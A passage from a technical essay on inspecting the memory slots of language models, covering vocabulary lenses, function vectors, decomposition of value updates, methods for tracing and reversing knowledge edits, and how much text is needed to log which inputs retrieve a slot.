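Even with the right gate, the projection ignores the layers above the slot, which the slot's contribution must pass through before it reaches the output matrix. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the same shortcut. It applies the final normalisation and the output matrix directly to the hidden state at an intermediate layer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, identifies its main limitation as the assumption that intermediate states use the same coordinates as the output. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model uses may never appear among the top tokens.

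*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) measured how inaccurate the logit lens can be. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average distribution over tokens differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of a model with 160 million parameters and a related one with 12 billion differed by 0.0068 bits. In two other models, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

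Their tuned lens adds a correction before the output matrix. For each layer, it learns a matrix A and a constant vector b that bring the hidden state h into the coordinates of the final layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

Training adjusts A and b to bring the resulting token distribution as close as possible to the model's actual output. This substantially reduced the bias. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it also produced interpretable predictions well before layer 21, the first layer where the logit lens did.

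To apply the tuned lens to one slot's contribution c, the inspector should use A without b, because adding c to the hidden state h changes the corrected vector from Ah + b to A(h + c) + b, a difference of Ac. The word list then comes from U(Ac), again with the weights of the final normalisation. However, Belrose and colleagues trained A on whole hidden states, so it may suit a single slot's small contribution less well.

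An inspector may not need a new lens after each update. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model finetuned from it. The lens was at most 0.3 bits per byte worse than one trained on Vicuna when tested on general text, and they found no significant difference on conversations. Sparse memory finetuning leaves the weights above the memory layer untouched, so a lens should be even easier to reuse, although the update may shift the hidden states.

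*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes another correction, the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it measures how a small change in the hidden state affects the final hidden state at the same and later positions, and averages this effect over a thousand prompts. The result is a matrix J, which replaces A. The lens suits memory slots because a slot's contribution is itself a small change to the hidden state. It gives readable results in earlier layers than the logit lens does, but the results are still noisy in roughly the first third of the model. It also covers only concepts that have a single token in the vocabulary, which is a problem for an answer such as "Walter Hagen".

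Some vectors remain unreadable even after the coordinates are corrected. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) describes a model trained specifically to be legible, whose feed-forward units respond to clear-cut conditions in the input. In 78% of the units, the response was both decisive and dependent on context. Oskin read the units' outputs through a tuned lens because the raw projection was unintelligible in the middle layers, but only about half of the units decoded to a category of words. Abstract concepts were the hardest to name. An ordinary memory layer is unlikely to do better, since it is not trained to be legible.

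Results from stored activations support the same conclusion. In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, Jumle (2026) tested a memory that needs no training. The system records how a statement such as "My dog's name is Pepper" changes the hidden states, then adds this change back in a later conversation. Jumle projected the stored vectors for 12 facts onto the vocabulary at every layer of two models, Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B. Halfway up the network, the correct word had a median rank of about 70,000 among 248,000 tokens. It entered the top ten only in roughly the last sixth of the layers. These vectors are averages of activations, and trained memory values might rank the answer highly at earlier layers. But the answer's absence from a middle layer's word list doesn't prove that the slot is unrelated to the fact.

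### Vectors that act without naming a word

A vector can also change the answer by triggering a computation in later layers. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied this with function vectors, which capture a task such as turning a verb into the past tense. Nadaf computed each vector by taking the average hidden state after 15 prompts with worked examples of the task and subtracting the average after 15 prompts without examples. Adding this vector to the hidden state on a new prompt makes the model perform the task. The experiment covered 12 tasks, each with eight wordings, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

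For the past tense, plurals and translation from English to Spanish, adding the vector produced the right answer more than 90% of the time. Yet the top 50 tokens of these vectors included fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "oman". Across the models, the average share of tokens that were a correct answer to any item in the task was between 0.3% and 3.5%, or fewer than two of the 50. The vector for naming a word's first letter was a partial exception, because in one model about 82% of its top tokens were single characters, though not the letters the answers required.

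Nadaf also looked for the answers in the model's hidden states without adding the vector. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, adding the vector worked but the logit lens did not find the answer at any layer. For capital cities in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, adding the vector at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy, while the correct answer was among the lens's top ten tokens at most 5.6% of the time. In a separate count of 14 such cases, a tuned lens resolved only one. Nadaf concludes that differences in coordinates between layers do not explain the gap. That conclusion is too strong, because this tuned lens could only rescale and shift each coordinate. Unlike the full matrix used by Belrose and colleagues, it could not mix coordinates, so it could not undo a rotation.

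A small neural network trained to predict the answer from the hidden state recovered five of the ten cases. To check whether it was only learning which answers are common, Nadaf trained a second network on shuffled answers. For the colours of objects, the right answer was among the first network's top ten predictions 82 to 88% of the time, compared with 88 to 99% for the second. Decoders trained to read memory slots need the same check.

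Function vectors and memory slots differ in origin, and the experiment does not establish how often a slot behaves like a function vector. Training can produce such slots, though, because gradient descent favors any change that makes the right answer more likely, whether the slot raises the answer's probability directly or makes a later layer produce the answer. The second mechanism seems more plausible in low memory layers, such as the one at layer 6 in Gupta and colleagues' model, because many layers remain to carry out the computation.

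### Several meanings in one vector

If several facts share a slot, its word list may mix several subjects, or one subject may fill the top of the list and hide the others. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method that separates the meanings of a dense neuron using only the neuron's weights and the output matrix.

The method relies on kurtosis, which measures how much a few extreme values dominate a distribution. For token scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

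Kurt(z) = average of (z − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

Normally distributed scores have a kurtosis of 3. If 20 of 50,000 tokens score 15 standard deviations above the rest, the kurtosis rises to about 20. Avrahamy and colleagues compared neurons that earlier research had linked to a single concept with random neurons from the same layers. The median single-concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random ones in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B.

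ROTATE searches for a vector v of the same length as the neuron's weight vector w that has a high kurtosis but still points in a similar direction. It minimises

L = −λ · log(1 + Kurt(Uv)) + 1 − cos(w, v)

where λ sets the balance between the two aims. The cosine term is essential, because without it the search could settle on any direction with a high kurtosis, whether or not the neuron had anything to do with it. After finding one such vector, which Avrahamy and colleagues call a vocabulary channel, the procedure masks the tokens that stand out in it and searches again, up to 50 times.

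One study tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. A language model described each channel of a neuron's input weights, then wrote new texts to fit the description. A channel passed if these texts activated the neuron more than unrelated texts did. Between 46% and 71% of the channels passed, compared with 33% to 49% of components from sparse autoencoders, a common tool for splitting activations into separate features, and 17% to 25% of random channels.

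The test of the output weights is more relevant to inspecting value vectors. Avrahamy and colleagues removed one channel from the output vector, inserted the vector into a prompt that makes the model put it into words, and counted how many of the channel's top 50 tokens appeared. The frequency of these tokens fell by 87 to 90%. Removing a different channel of the same neuron raised their frequency by 14 to 24% on average, though the results varied very widely. The channels therefore seem to be separable parts of the vector.

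Working down the original word list is not an adequate substitute. In Gemma, the researchers also tried taking the top tokens of the unmodified projection, then masking them and taking the next group, but this did no better than chance.

For a gated memory slot, the vector to decompose is (v ⊙ g(x))W₂, so different gates may yield different channels. ROTATE also doesn't solve the problem of the middle layers. Avrahamy and colleagues chose layers for their main tests where the weights align well with the vocabulary, and the gains over random channels were largest in the middle-to-late layers. A first use of their finding that takes less compute is to calculate the kurtosis of every changed slot under its usual gate and read the slots with the highest values first. A low value is not a reason to discard a slot, since the slot may hold several meanings at once or, like a function vector, none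 that can be put into a word.

### The right word without its role

A list may contain the expected word but not show the most important part of the statement. Jumle also stored dislikes, such as "I can't stand jazz music", and varied the state that the system subtracts when it writes the vector. The subtracted state was either the state after the opposite statement, the average state after eight similar statements about other things, or the state without any such statement.

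The table below gives the results for the 2B and 9B models. A positive number in the middle column means the word list favours things the user would like over the disliked thing. A positive number in the last column means the model's recommendations moved away from the disliked thing.

| State subtracted | Word scores (2B / 9B) | Change in recommendations (2B / 9B) |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite statement | +3.7 / +4.2 | +0.23 / +0.25 |
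| Average of eight similar statements | −10.6 / −11.6 | −0.38 / −0.37 |
| No statement | −3.2 / −3.6 | −0.25 / −0.31 |

With two of the three options, the system kept the topic but reversed the user's attitude. When a user who could not stand jazz asked for music to cook to, the 9B model suggested Miles Davis. The evidence covers only seven or eight dislikes in two models from one family, and language models judged the replies. Still, the word list matched the direction of the behaviour in every row, even when that was the opposite of what the user had said.

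Facts lost their role in a similar way. The stored vector for the dog's name raised "Pepper" in the last layers, but at a higher strength the model typically repeated "Pepper" over and over. At best, 15% of replies used a stored fact correctly and coherently, compared with at least 96% when the fact was in the prompt. Finding the right answer at the top of a slot's list therefore doesn't show that the model can use the fact.

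The word list for a trained memory slot may not show the user's attitude, even when the update has worked perfectly. To complete the sentence "The user can't stand jazz", a slot that the model reads after "stand" has to raise the probability of "jazz". A slot that completes "The user loves jazz" has to do the same. The two slots can have identical value vectors and differ only in the inputs that retrieve them.

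## Reading the change to a slot instead of its whole content

An update adds a vector, Δv, to the value a slot already stores, so the old content remains. Under a fixed gate, the vocabulary projection of the new value vector is the projection of the old one plus the projection of Δv. Suppose "golf" scored 6 before the update, and the update raises "Hagen" from 0 to 3. "Golf" still ranks first, so someone who projects only the new vector could conclude that the slot has nothing to do with Hagen.

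Subtracting the old vector solves this problem because the list for the difference shows only the words that the update raised or lowered. But the difference does not show what the slot contributes in total. If the slot's score for "Hagen" had been −10 before, the same update would raise it only to −7, and the slot would still make "Hagen" less likely. An inspector should read the difference to see what the model learned and the whole vector to see what the slot now does.

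### What one training step writes

The content of a difference follows from the equations of the memory layer. Let δₜ be the error signal at token position t, meaning the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output there. It points in the direction in which a change to the output would raise the loss fastest. Working back through W₂ and the gate gₜ gives the gradient for the weighted sum of values yₜ:

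∂L/∂yₜ = gₜ ⊙ W₂δₜ

Slot i enters yₜ with retrieval weight sᵢ,ₜ, so its own gradient is this vector times sᵢ,ₜ, added up over all positions. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η then changes each selected slot by

Δvᵢ = −η Σₜ sᵢ,ₜ (gₜ ⊙ W₂δₜ)

This assumes that the layer sums its heads' outputs, so that sᵢ,ₜ is the slot's total weight over all heads. If the layer concatenated the outputs instead, each head would receive a different part of the error signal.

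We call the vector mₜ = −η(gₜ ⊙ W₂δₜ) the message of position t. If only one position contributes, then Δvᵢ = sᵢm, so all the selected slots move in the same direction, each by a distance proportional to its retrieval weight. The changes to a hundred slots would then all store the same message at different strengths.

With more positions, we can stack the differences into a matrix D with one row per slot. Then D = SM, where S contains the retrieval weights and each row of M is one message. The rank of D, the number of independent directions among its rows, cannot exceed the number of positions. We derived all of this rather than measuring it.

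For a realistic batch, this limit on the rank guarantees very little. Lin and colleagues filled each TriviaQA batch with 64 paraphrases. At 15 tokens each, that makes 960 positions for 500 trained slots, so every slot could move in its own direction. The changed set holds few messages only if many positions have similar messages or almost no error. Both seem likely, because the model has to predict the same answer in every paraphrase, and a trained model already predicts most of the connecting words well.

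Lin and colleagues gave each paraphrase in the batch its own padded sequence, because a model that sees several paraphrases in one context can copy the answer. Copying leaves little error, so training would change the slots very little.

The gate affects a message twice, once during training and again when the model reads the slot. If the same position reads its changed slots again, the layer's output changes by

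(Σᵢ sᵢ²) · (m ⊙ g)W₂

The inner product of this change with the error signal δ is −η(Σᵢ sᵢ²)‖g ⊙ W₂δ‖², which is zero or negative, so a small enough step lowers the loss. But the gate and W₂ scale some coordinates more than others, so the answer may not be the top word even when the loss falls.

### Repeated steps and AdamW

In a model with a single memory layer, repeating an identical batch does not raise the limit on the rank. The retrieval weights and gates are the same each time and only δₜ changes, so the successive messages of a position add up to one vector. New paraphrases and new facts do raise the limit, because they add positions. In Memory+, each layer that reads a shared slot writes to it through its own gate and W₂.

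AdamW changes the updates more. Lin and colleagues found that its step sizes, momentum and weight decay interacted with sparsity in unexpected ways. AdamW divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running measure of that coordinate's size, so on the first step every coordinate moves by about η, up or down. The derivation suggests that slots read by a single position still move in the same direction on that step, but all equally far, whatever their retrieval weights. When several positions contribute, the division can turn a few shared messages into updates in many different directions.

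Weight decay is more misleading because it shrinks the old vector, which puts the slot's old words at the bottom of the difference's list, as if the model had unlearned them. To correct for this, the inspector can measure the factor c by which untrained rows shrank and use v(after) − c · v(before) as the difference.

### From many differences to a few directions

A singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions that many slots share. It splits D into a sum of simple parts:

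D = Σₖ σₖ cₖ dₖᵀ

Here dₖ is a direction in the space of value vectors, cₖ has one entry per slot, and σₖ is the strength of the part. The parts come in order of strength. The procedure is as follows:

1. Subtract the tables, drop the rows that barely changed and stack the rest. Do not centre the rows, as many programs for principal component analysis do by default, because this can remove a message that all the slots share.
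2. Compute the decomposition and the share σₖ²/Σσ² of each part. For comparison, if 500 slots moved equally far in random directions with 1,024 coordinates, the strongest part would have a share of only about 0.6%.
3. Project each leading direction onto the vocabulary, using a gate from the texts that taught the fact. The decomposition leaves the sign open, so flip a direction if most of its large slot entries are negative.
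4. List the slots with the largest entries σₖcₖ for each direction.
5. Read separately any slot whose difference the leading directions do not reproduce well.

An invented example with four slots and two of the TriviaQA facts shows what can go right and wrong. The message for the text about the *Rising Damp* cat raises "Vienna" by 10, and the message for the text about the British Open raises "Hagen" by 5. Only one position in each text matters, each word has its own coordinate, and the gate and W₂ change nothing.

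| Slot | Old top word | Weight in cat text | Weight in golf text | Change to "Vienna" | Change to "Hagen" | New top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "cat" (8) | 0.6 | 0 | +6 | 0 | "cat" |
| 2 | "was" (9) | 0.2 | 0.2 | +2 | +1 | "was" |
| 3 | "name" (7) | 0.2 | 0.2 | +2 | +1 | "name" |
| 4 | "golf" (6) | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | +3 | "golf" |

No slot has a new top word, so reading the whole vectors doesn't show the change. Decomposing the differences gives only two directions. The first is almost pure "Vienna" (0.99, with 0.12 of "Hagen") and accounts for 81% of the total squared length. Its entries for the four slots are 6.0, 2.1, 2.1 and 0.4. The second is almost pure "Hagen", with entries of −0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 3.0.

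This clean result depends on the two messages having different strengths. If the cat text had raised "Vienna" by only 5, the first direction would contain equal parts of "Vienna" and "Hagen", and the second would raise "Vienna" and lower "Hagen". An inspector might wrongly conclude from the second direction that the update replaced one answer with the other.

Retrieval weights are positive, so if a direction represents a single message, all the slots that carry it should have entries with the same sign. In the second direction, slot 1 has an entry of +2.1 and slot 4 has −2.1, which suggests that this direction mixes messages. If the training texts are available, the inspector can log their retrieval weights and solve D = SM for the messages. In the example, this recovers both messages exactly.

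### What a gradient looks like in words

The error signal can also be turned into words, as Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) did in *Backward Lens* for dense feed-forward layers in GPT-2 and Llama 2. They used 100 prompts from CounterFact, a dataset for testing methods that rewrite single facts. For each prompt, they computed one gradient towards a new answer, with plain gradient descent and no batching.

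At the top of the model the error signal has a simple form. Leaving out the final normalisation, and writing p_w for the probability of token w and u_w for its row in the output matrix,

−δ = (1 − p_target) u_target − Σ p_w u_w, summed over all other tokens w

Training moves weights along −δ. If the new answer has probability 0.01 and the old one has 0.6, the step adds 0.99 times the new answer's row and subtracts 0.6 times the old one's. The residual connections pass this vector down to the lower layers, and the layers in between add their effects to it.

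Katz and colleagues describe the result as "imprint and shift". In the imprint, a neuron's input weights gain or lose a copy of the layer's current input, which changes how strongly the neuron responds to similar inputs later. In the shift, the output vectors move towards the new answer. Sparse memory finetuning keeps the keys fixed, so only the shift can occur.

In one example, Katz and colleagues change the completion of "Lionel Messi plays for" from "Barcelona" to "Paris". In layer 14 of GPT-2 medium, the largest changes to the output vectors had "Paris" at the top of their token lists. Some moderate changes had it at the bottom, which Katz and colleagues explain by the negative activations of those neurons. The smallest changes gave a comma, "the" and "and", the same tokens that a vector of zeros gives. Projecting a very small change to a slot may likewise produce a list of common words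 unrelated to the update.

The rank of the gradient equalled the number of tokens in the prompt in more than 98.5% of cases, except in the last layer, where it was one. Yet most of the error signals were close to zero. The large ones were at the subject's tokens in the first layers, and at the prompt's last token around the second quarter of the layers. This supports counting strong directions instead of relying on the rank, although the evidence comes from single prompts in dense layers. The word lists were harder to explain in the lower layers.

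Katz and colleagues then tested whether the shift is enough to change an answer. They added the new answer's row from the output matrix to one feed-forward matrix, scaled by the layer's input at the last token, without using the gradient. On 1,000 CounterFact facts, this performed about as well as the leading editing methods on the edited prompt, but worse than ROME, an established method, on paraphrases. Writing an answer into a layer can therefore make the model produce it without making the fact available in other wordings.

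### Recovering a fact without the old weights

Subtraction requires the table from before the update. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies the harder case in which an inspector has only the edited model and does not know what was edited. It covers methods that write facts directly into dense matrices. ROME, for example, adds a rank-one matrix to the output matrix of one feed-forward layer. Each row then changes by a multiple of the same vector, as slots do when only one position contributes.

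Their method, EditScope, always feeds the model the same five meaningless tokens, with the edited matrix in its usual place. It then trains one layer of the model to output the edit's new answer, or object. The training set is 600 edited matrices with known answers. The first column of results comes from 300 further edits in the main tests, with the same 20 relations as the training set, such as "works for". The second comes from edits with 11 relations absent from training.

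| Editing method | Model | Correct object, same relations | Correct object, new relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| ROME | GPT-J-6B | 97.6% | 94.4% |
| ROME | Llama-3-8B | 96.5% | 91.2% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 87.5% |
| MEND | GPT2-XL | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| MEND | GPT-J-6B | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 83.4% |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 66.2% | 61.2% |
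| AlphaEdit | GPT2-XL | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama-3-8B | 2.8% | 0.1% |

MEND uses a separately trained network to compute the change. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, and AlphaEdit restricts it to directions that should not disturb existing knowledge. A variant of ROME scored within three percentage points of the original on the same relations.

EditScope fails on AlphaEdit even though the edits themselves worked, so a model can store a new fact that this kind of decoder cannot recover. Youssef and colleagues attribute EditScope's high scores on the other methods to overfitting, which makes the new object far too prominent in the weights. AlphaEdit avoids this. The low scores on AlphaEdit also make it unlikely that EditScope succeeds on the other methods just by guessing common answers.

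Even a correct object doesn't show how it relates to the subject, since "Paris" could be where someone works, was born or died. A simple classifier trained on compressed versions of ROME-edited matrices identified the relation among 30 candidates in 65% of cases for GPT2-XL but only 27% for Llama-3-8B, compared with about 4% for guessing. Neither method recovers the subject.

### When several edits share a matrix

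Youssef and colleagues tested EditScope only on matrices with one edit each. Their evidence on shared matrices is about reversing edits. They decompose the edited matrix itself and delete its k strongest parts, because they expect the edit to dominate those parts. This is nearly exact for ROME in GPT2-XL, where the strongest part has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true update. In Llama-3-8B, no part has a similarity above 0.37, so the edit is spread over several parts.

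After deletion, the model gave its original next word for up to 94.5% of ROME edits in GPT2-XL, 80% in GPT-J-6B and Llama-3-8B, and 63% in Qwen2.5-7B. With 1,000 MEMIT edits in the same matrices, the best result in Mistral-7B fell from 75% to 67%, and the number of parts to delete rose from 56 to 490. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best result fell from 55% to 47%, and the number of parts rose from 33 to 1,065. AlphaEdit edits were about as reversible in batches of 1,000 as on their own, but even a single edit required deleting hundreds or thousands of parts. Deletion removes all the edits together, and the inspector cannot learn from it what any of them contained.

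*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes some edits and keeps others by adjusting the leading parts rather than deleting them. The method multiplies every entry of the leading singular vectors by a trainable factor between 0 and 1, then restores each vector's length. (These factors are unrelated to the gate of a memory layer.) The inspector must already know the subject and relation of each fact to be reversed. Training brings the model's answers for these facts close to those of a model without the leading parts, which stands in for the missing original.

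In the main experiments, 100 edits share the weights. The table shows the CounterFact results for reversing 50 of them, averaged over two runs. Agreement means that two models predict the same next token.

| Method and model | Reversed facts: agreement with original, before | Same, after | Other 50 facts: agreement with edited model, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT2-XL | 21% | 96% | 74% |
| ROME, Mistral-7B | 31% | 84% | 90% |
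| ROME, Llama-3-8B | 28% | 76% | 84% |
| MEMIT, GPT2-XL | 47% | 82% | 84% |
| MEMIT, Mistral-7B | 24% | 62% | 70% |
| MEMIT, Llama-3-8B | 21% | 59% | 55% |

Reversing one fact at a time disturbed the others much less than reversing 50 did. For ROME in GPT2-XL, the KL divergence from the edited model on the remaining facts was 0.058 when one fact was reversed and 0.497 when 50 were.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that a moderate number of edits occupy sparse and largely separate entries of the singular vectors. The results are consistent with this but don't establish it. The method trains about two million factors for one GPT2-XL matrix, and with that many it could suppress some answers without locating where the model stores them. A simpler baseline, which edits the chosen facts back with AlphaEdit, preserved the other facts better in all six settings in the table, but on ZsRE, a second dataset,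 the new method usually preserved them better.

### From dense matrices to slots

The arithmetic of the shift is the same for slots, except that retrieval weights replace activations and the calculation also includes the gate and W₂. An inspector with the tables from before and after the update has an easier task than Youssef and colleagues, because subtracting the old table from the new one removes the old content exactly. Each row of the table belongs to one slot, so facts that use different slots are separate before any decomposition. Entry-wise shrinking is needed only where facts share slots.

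The answer's prominence is much less certain. ROME computes a single vector to force one answer, while sparse memory finetuning takes gradient steps on dozens of paraphrases. The result could be as readable as a ROME edit or as unreadable as an AlphaEdit one, and none of these experiments used memory slots. A decoder like EditScope would also need hundreds of updates with known answers. These might take little compute to produce, since Lin and colleagues teach one fact per training step, but each update would have to start from the same table.

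An engineer can easily test the derivation by teaching a model one fact in a single step of plain gradient descent, logging the retrieval weights and decomposing the differences. If the slots share a message, each of the first few directions should account for far more than 0.6% of the squared length. If a direction comes mainly from one position, the slot entries for that direction should also increase with the retrieval weights at that position.

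## Finding which inputs retrieve a slot

The value difference shows what an update added to a slot, but the model uses this content only on inputs that retrieve the slot. The weights do not list those inputs, so an inspector has to run text through the model, record which slots it reads, and look for what the texts that retrieve the slot have in common. The result depends heavily on how much text the inspector uses and where it comes from.

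### Why a key cannot be read like a sentence

If W_q is the matrix that turns the hidden state x into a query, a slot's match score in one head is

q · keyᵢ = (W_q x) · keyᵢ = x · (W_qᵀ keyᵢ)

Multiplying a key by W_qᵀ therefore moves it into the coordinates of the hidden state. We could compare it there with the vectors of single tokens, but by layer 12 the hidden state no longer represents a single token, because the layers below have mixed in information from the preceding text. For example, "Open" produces different queries after "the British" and after "Please".

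With product keys, a slot shares each half of its key with 1,023 other slots in a table of about a million. Even with an exact description of both halves, we could not tell when the model reads the slot, because each head reads only a limited number of the highest-scoring slots. Suppose the slot scores 5.0 on two inputs. If 20 slots score higher on the first input and 40 on the second, a head that reads 32 slots will read it only on the first.

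Zhao and Jones can trace a retrieved slot to the tokens that last wrote to it, because their model writes to its memory as it processes text. There is no such record for a table trained in the ordinary way, so anyone inspecting it has to work out from examples which inputs retrieve a slot.

### Building a read log and inverting it

1. Collect the training texts, the test questions and a large sample of ordinary text. Switch the model to evaluation mode. Lample and colleagues normalise queries over the batch, so in training mode a token's query would also depend on unrelated texts.
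2. For each read, record the slot, layer, head, text, token position, retrieval weight and raw match score. The head matters because every head has its own keys, so one slot can have four unrelated kinds of trigger.
3. Keep the entries for the changed set and for a random sample of unchanged slots. A full log of 10 million tokens has 1.28 billion entries, but 500 average slots account for only about 610,000.
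4. Invert the log by grouping the entries by slot instead of by text, and sort each group by retrieval weight.
5. Read about ten of the strongest examples, ten from around the median and ten of the weakest. Take at most one from each document, and show the preceding text and the token that follows.

The raw score is necessary because retrieval weights are relative. Two slots with scores of 2 and 1 get the same weights as two with scores of 12 and 11. A slot can therefore have a high weight on an input it matches poorly if the other slots match even worse.

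Results from other kinds of units support reading beyond the strongest examples. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Llama 3.1 70B described sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma 2 9B from examples and also scored the descriptions. The scores were higher when the examples came from the whole range of activations than when they came only from the top. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) found a learned bias in an image model that showed in mid-range examples but not in the strongest ones.

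If a slot has too few examples, the inspector can also log near misses, the inputs for which the slot was a candidate but narrowly missed selection. At every token, each head compares 1,024 candidate slots and keeps 32. With four heads, the average slot is a candidate once in 256 tokens, 32 times as often as the model reads it. Near misses are weaker evidence than reads, but they suggest where to look for more examples.

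### When one log serves both models

In a model with a single memory layer, updating only the value vectors does not change retrieval, so the same retrieval log is valid for both the old and the updated model. For the same reason, Lin and colleagues can store their background read counts with the model and never recompute them.

This holds only for a fixed text. If the updated model writes "Vienna" where the old one wrote something else, the two texts differ from that point and so do the reads. The inspector should therefore give both models the same text rather than let each write its own. Different hardware or number formats can also change which of two nearly tied slots takes the last place.

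If a model has several memory layers, only the reads in the lowest one are certain to stay the same after an update, because changed values there can shift the queries in the layers above. The three memory layers in Berges and colleagues' Memory+ model share their values, so updating a slot can change whether a higher layer reads that slot.

A very small shift can only swap slots close to the cut-off. The last of the 32 slots has the smallest weight, and the weights sum to one, so its weight is at most 1/32, or about 0.03. Larger shifts can replace many slots. The inspector can measure the effect by logging which slots each model reads and counting the shared reads in each layer. The two models compute exactly the same thing until the first token where any memory layer reads a changed slot, so the comparison can start there.

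### What annotators found in dense layers

The best-known study of trigger examples concerns dense feed-forward layers, where a neuron's input weights act as the key. Geva and colleagues sampled ten keys from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, or 160 of its 65,536 keys. They ran every prefix of every training sentence through the model. The sentence "I love dogs", for instance, has the prefixes "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". For each key, they kept the 25 prefixes that activated it most strongly as its trigger examples.

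Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 prefixes. One student examined each key. They labelled a pattern shallow if it was a repeated word or phrase and semantic if it was a recurring topic. They found at least one pattern for every key, with an average of 3.6 per key, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the prefixes.

Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones were more common in layers 10 to 16. One key in layer 1 responded to prefixes ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. Of the 25 prefixes for a key in layer 5, 21 end in the word "press", but some are about journalists, others about pressing a button and one about a wrestling move. A reader who saw a shorter list with only the prefixes about journalists would think the key responds to that topic, when it responds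 to the word "press".

The average of 3.6 patterns also means that a typical key had no single meaning, even among its strongest examples. The students saw no randomly chosen prefixes for comparison, so the study does not show how many patterns they would have found by chance.

A later study with a stricter criterion found far fewer interpretable units. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, sampled 50 neurons from layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B and took the ten texts that most activated each neuron from a corpus of 200 million tokens. One of the researchers judged 6 neurons superficial (responding to surface features such as a particular word), 8 conceptual and 36 uninterpretable.

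Ye and colleagues also tested a version of the layer that keeps only the ten highest activations at each token, which is closer to how a memory layer reads. In this version, 9 neurons were superficial, 9 conceptual and 32 uninterpretable. With only 50 neurons and one annotator, an increase from 14 to 18 readable neurons is too small to show that sparse reading helps.

The two studies differ in model, corpus and number of examples, but their different criteria for a pattern probably explain much of the gap in their results. Geva and colleagues needed a pattern in only three of 25 examples, while Ye and colleagues required a clear pattern for the neuron as a whole. Anyone who reports that a slot is readable should therefore also give the share of examples that fit the description.

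### Reads at the ends of names

For memory slots, the main published observation comes from Lin and colleagues, who compared core sets with the slots that TF-IDF ranks highest. They shaded the tokens in sentences by how many slots from these sets the model reads at each one. The darkest tokens often fall at the boundaries of names, which they took as a hint about where the model reads and writes facts.

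A plausible reason for this pattern is that a model processing text from left to right cannot identify "Walter Hagen" until it reaches "Hagen", so the end of a name is the first place where it can look up facts about that person. But the evidence is visual and covers only three facts. Lin and colleagues do not report how often the reads fall on boundaries, or how often the reads of other slots do.

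It is also unclear which position the shading marks. Lin and colleagues describe it both as the slots read at a token and as the slots read "when predicting that token", which would be one position earlier. A dark "Hagen" could therefore mean that the model reads these slots either after seeing the full name or while producing its last part.

A read log could settle both points. The inspector marks the last token of every name, then compares the share of reads that fall on these tokens with the share of all tokens they make up. Suppose they make up 10% of tokens but account for 40% of the changed slots' reads. If they also account for 40% of unchanged slots' reads, the pattern is general to the memory layer. If they account for close to 10%, the pattern is specific to the changed slots.

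### How much text is enough

At 128 reads per token and 1,048,576 slots, the model reads the average slot once in 8,192 tokens, but use varies widely between slots. Lample and colleagues measured slot use on 5,000 news articles with a table of this size. Their training articles averaged about 700 words, so the test articles probably contained around 3.5 million words, enough to read the average slot more than 400 times. But the model never read 19.7% of the slots, and a version without query normalisation never read 74.2%.

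Sparse memory finetuning makes the problem worse because it uses TF-IDF to select slots that the model seldom reads when processing ordinary text. Suppose the model reads a slot once in each of 2 background batches out of 1,000, and each batch has 4,096 tokens. It then reads the slot about once every two million tokens.

| How often the model reads the slot | Expected reads in 10 million tokens | Tokens needed to expect 25 reads |
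|---|---|---|
| Once in 8,192 tokens (the average) | 1,221 | 204,800 |
| Once in 100,000 | 100 | 2.5 million |
| Once in 2 million | 5 | 50 million |
| Once in 100 million | 0.1 | 2.5 billion |

A slot with no reads at all may still be active. If the model reads it with probability p at each token, the chance of no reads in n independent tokens is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

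p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a slot isn't read in 10 million tokens, its true read rate could still be almost 3 in 10 million. A service that processes a billion tokens a day could therefore read the slot about 300 times daily. For 95% confidence across 500 slots with no observed reads, the upper limit on each slot's rate rises to about 9 in 10 million.

Even these limits are optimistic, because tokens from the same document are not independent. If the documents average 1,000 tokens, 10 million tokens come from only 10,000 documents. For a slot that responds to a document's subject, the inspector can conclude only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 similar documents trigger it. The limit also applies only to the kind of text in the sample, so a sample of news provides almost no information about a slot that responds to program code.

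### Patterns that come from the corpus

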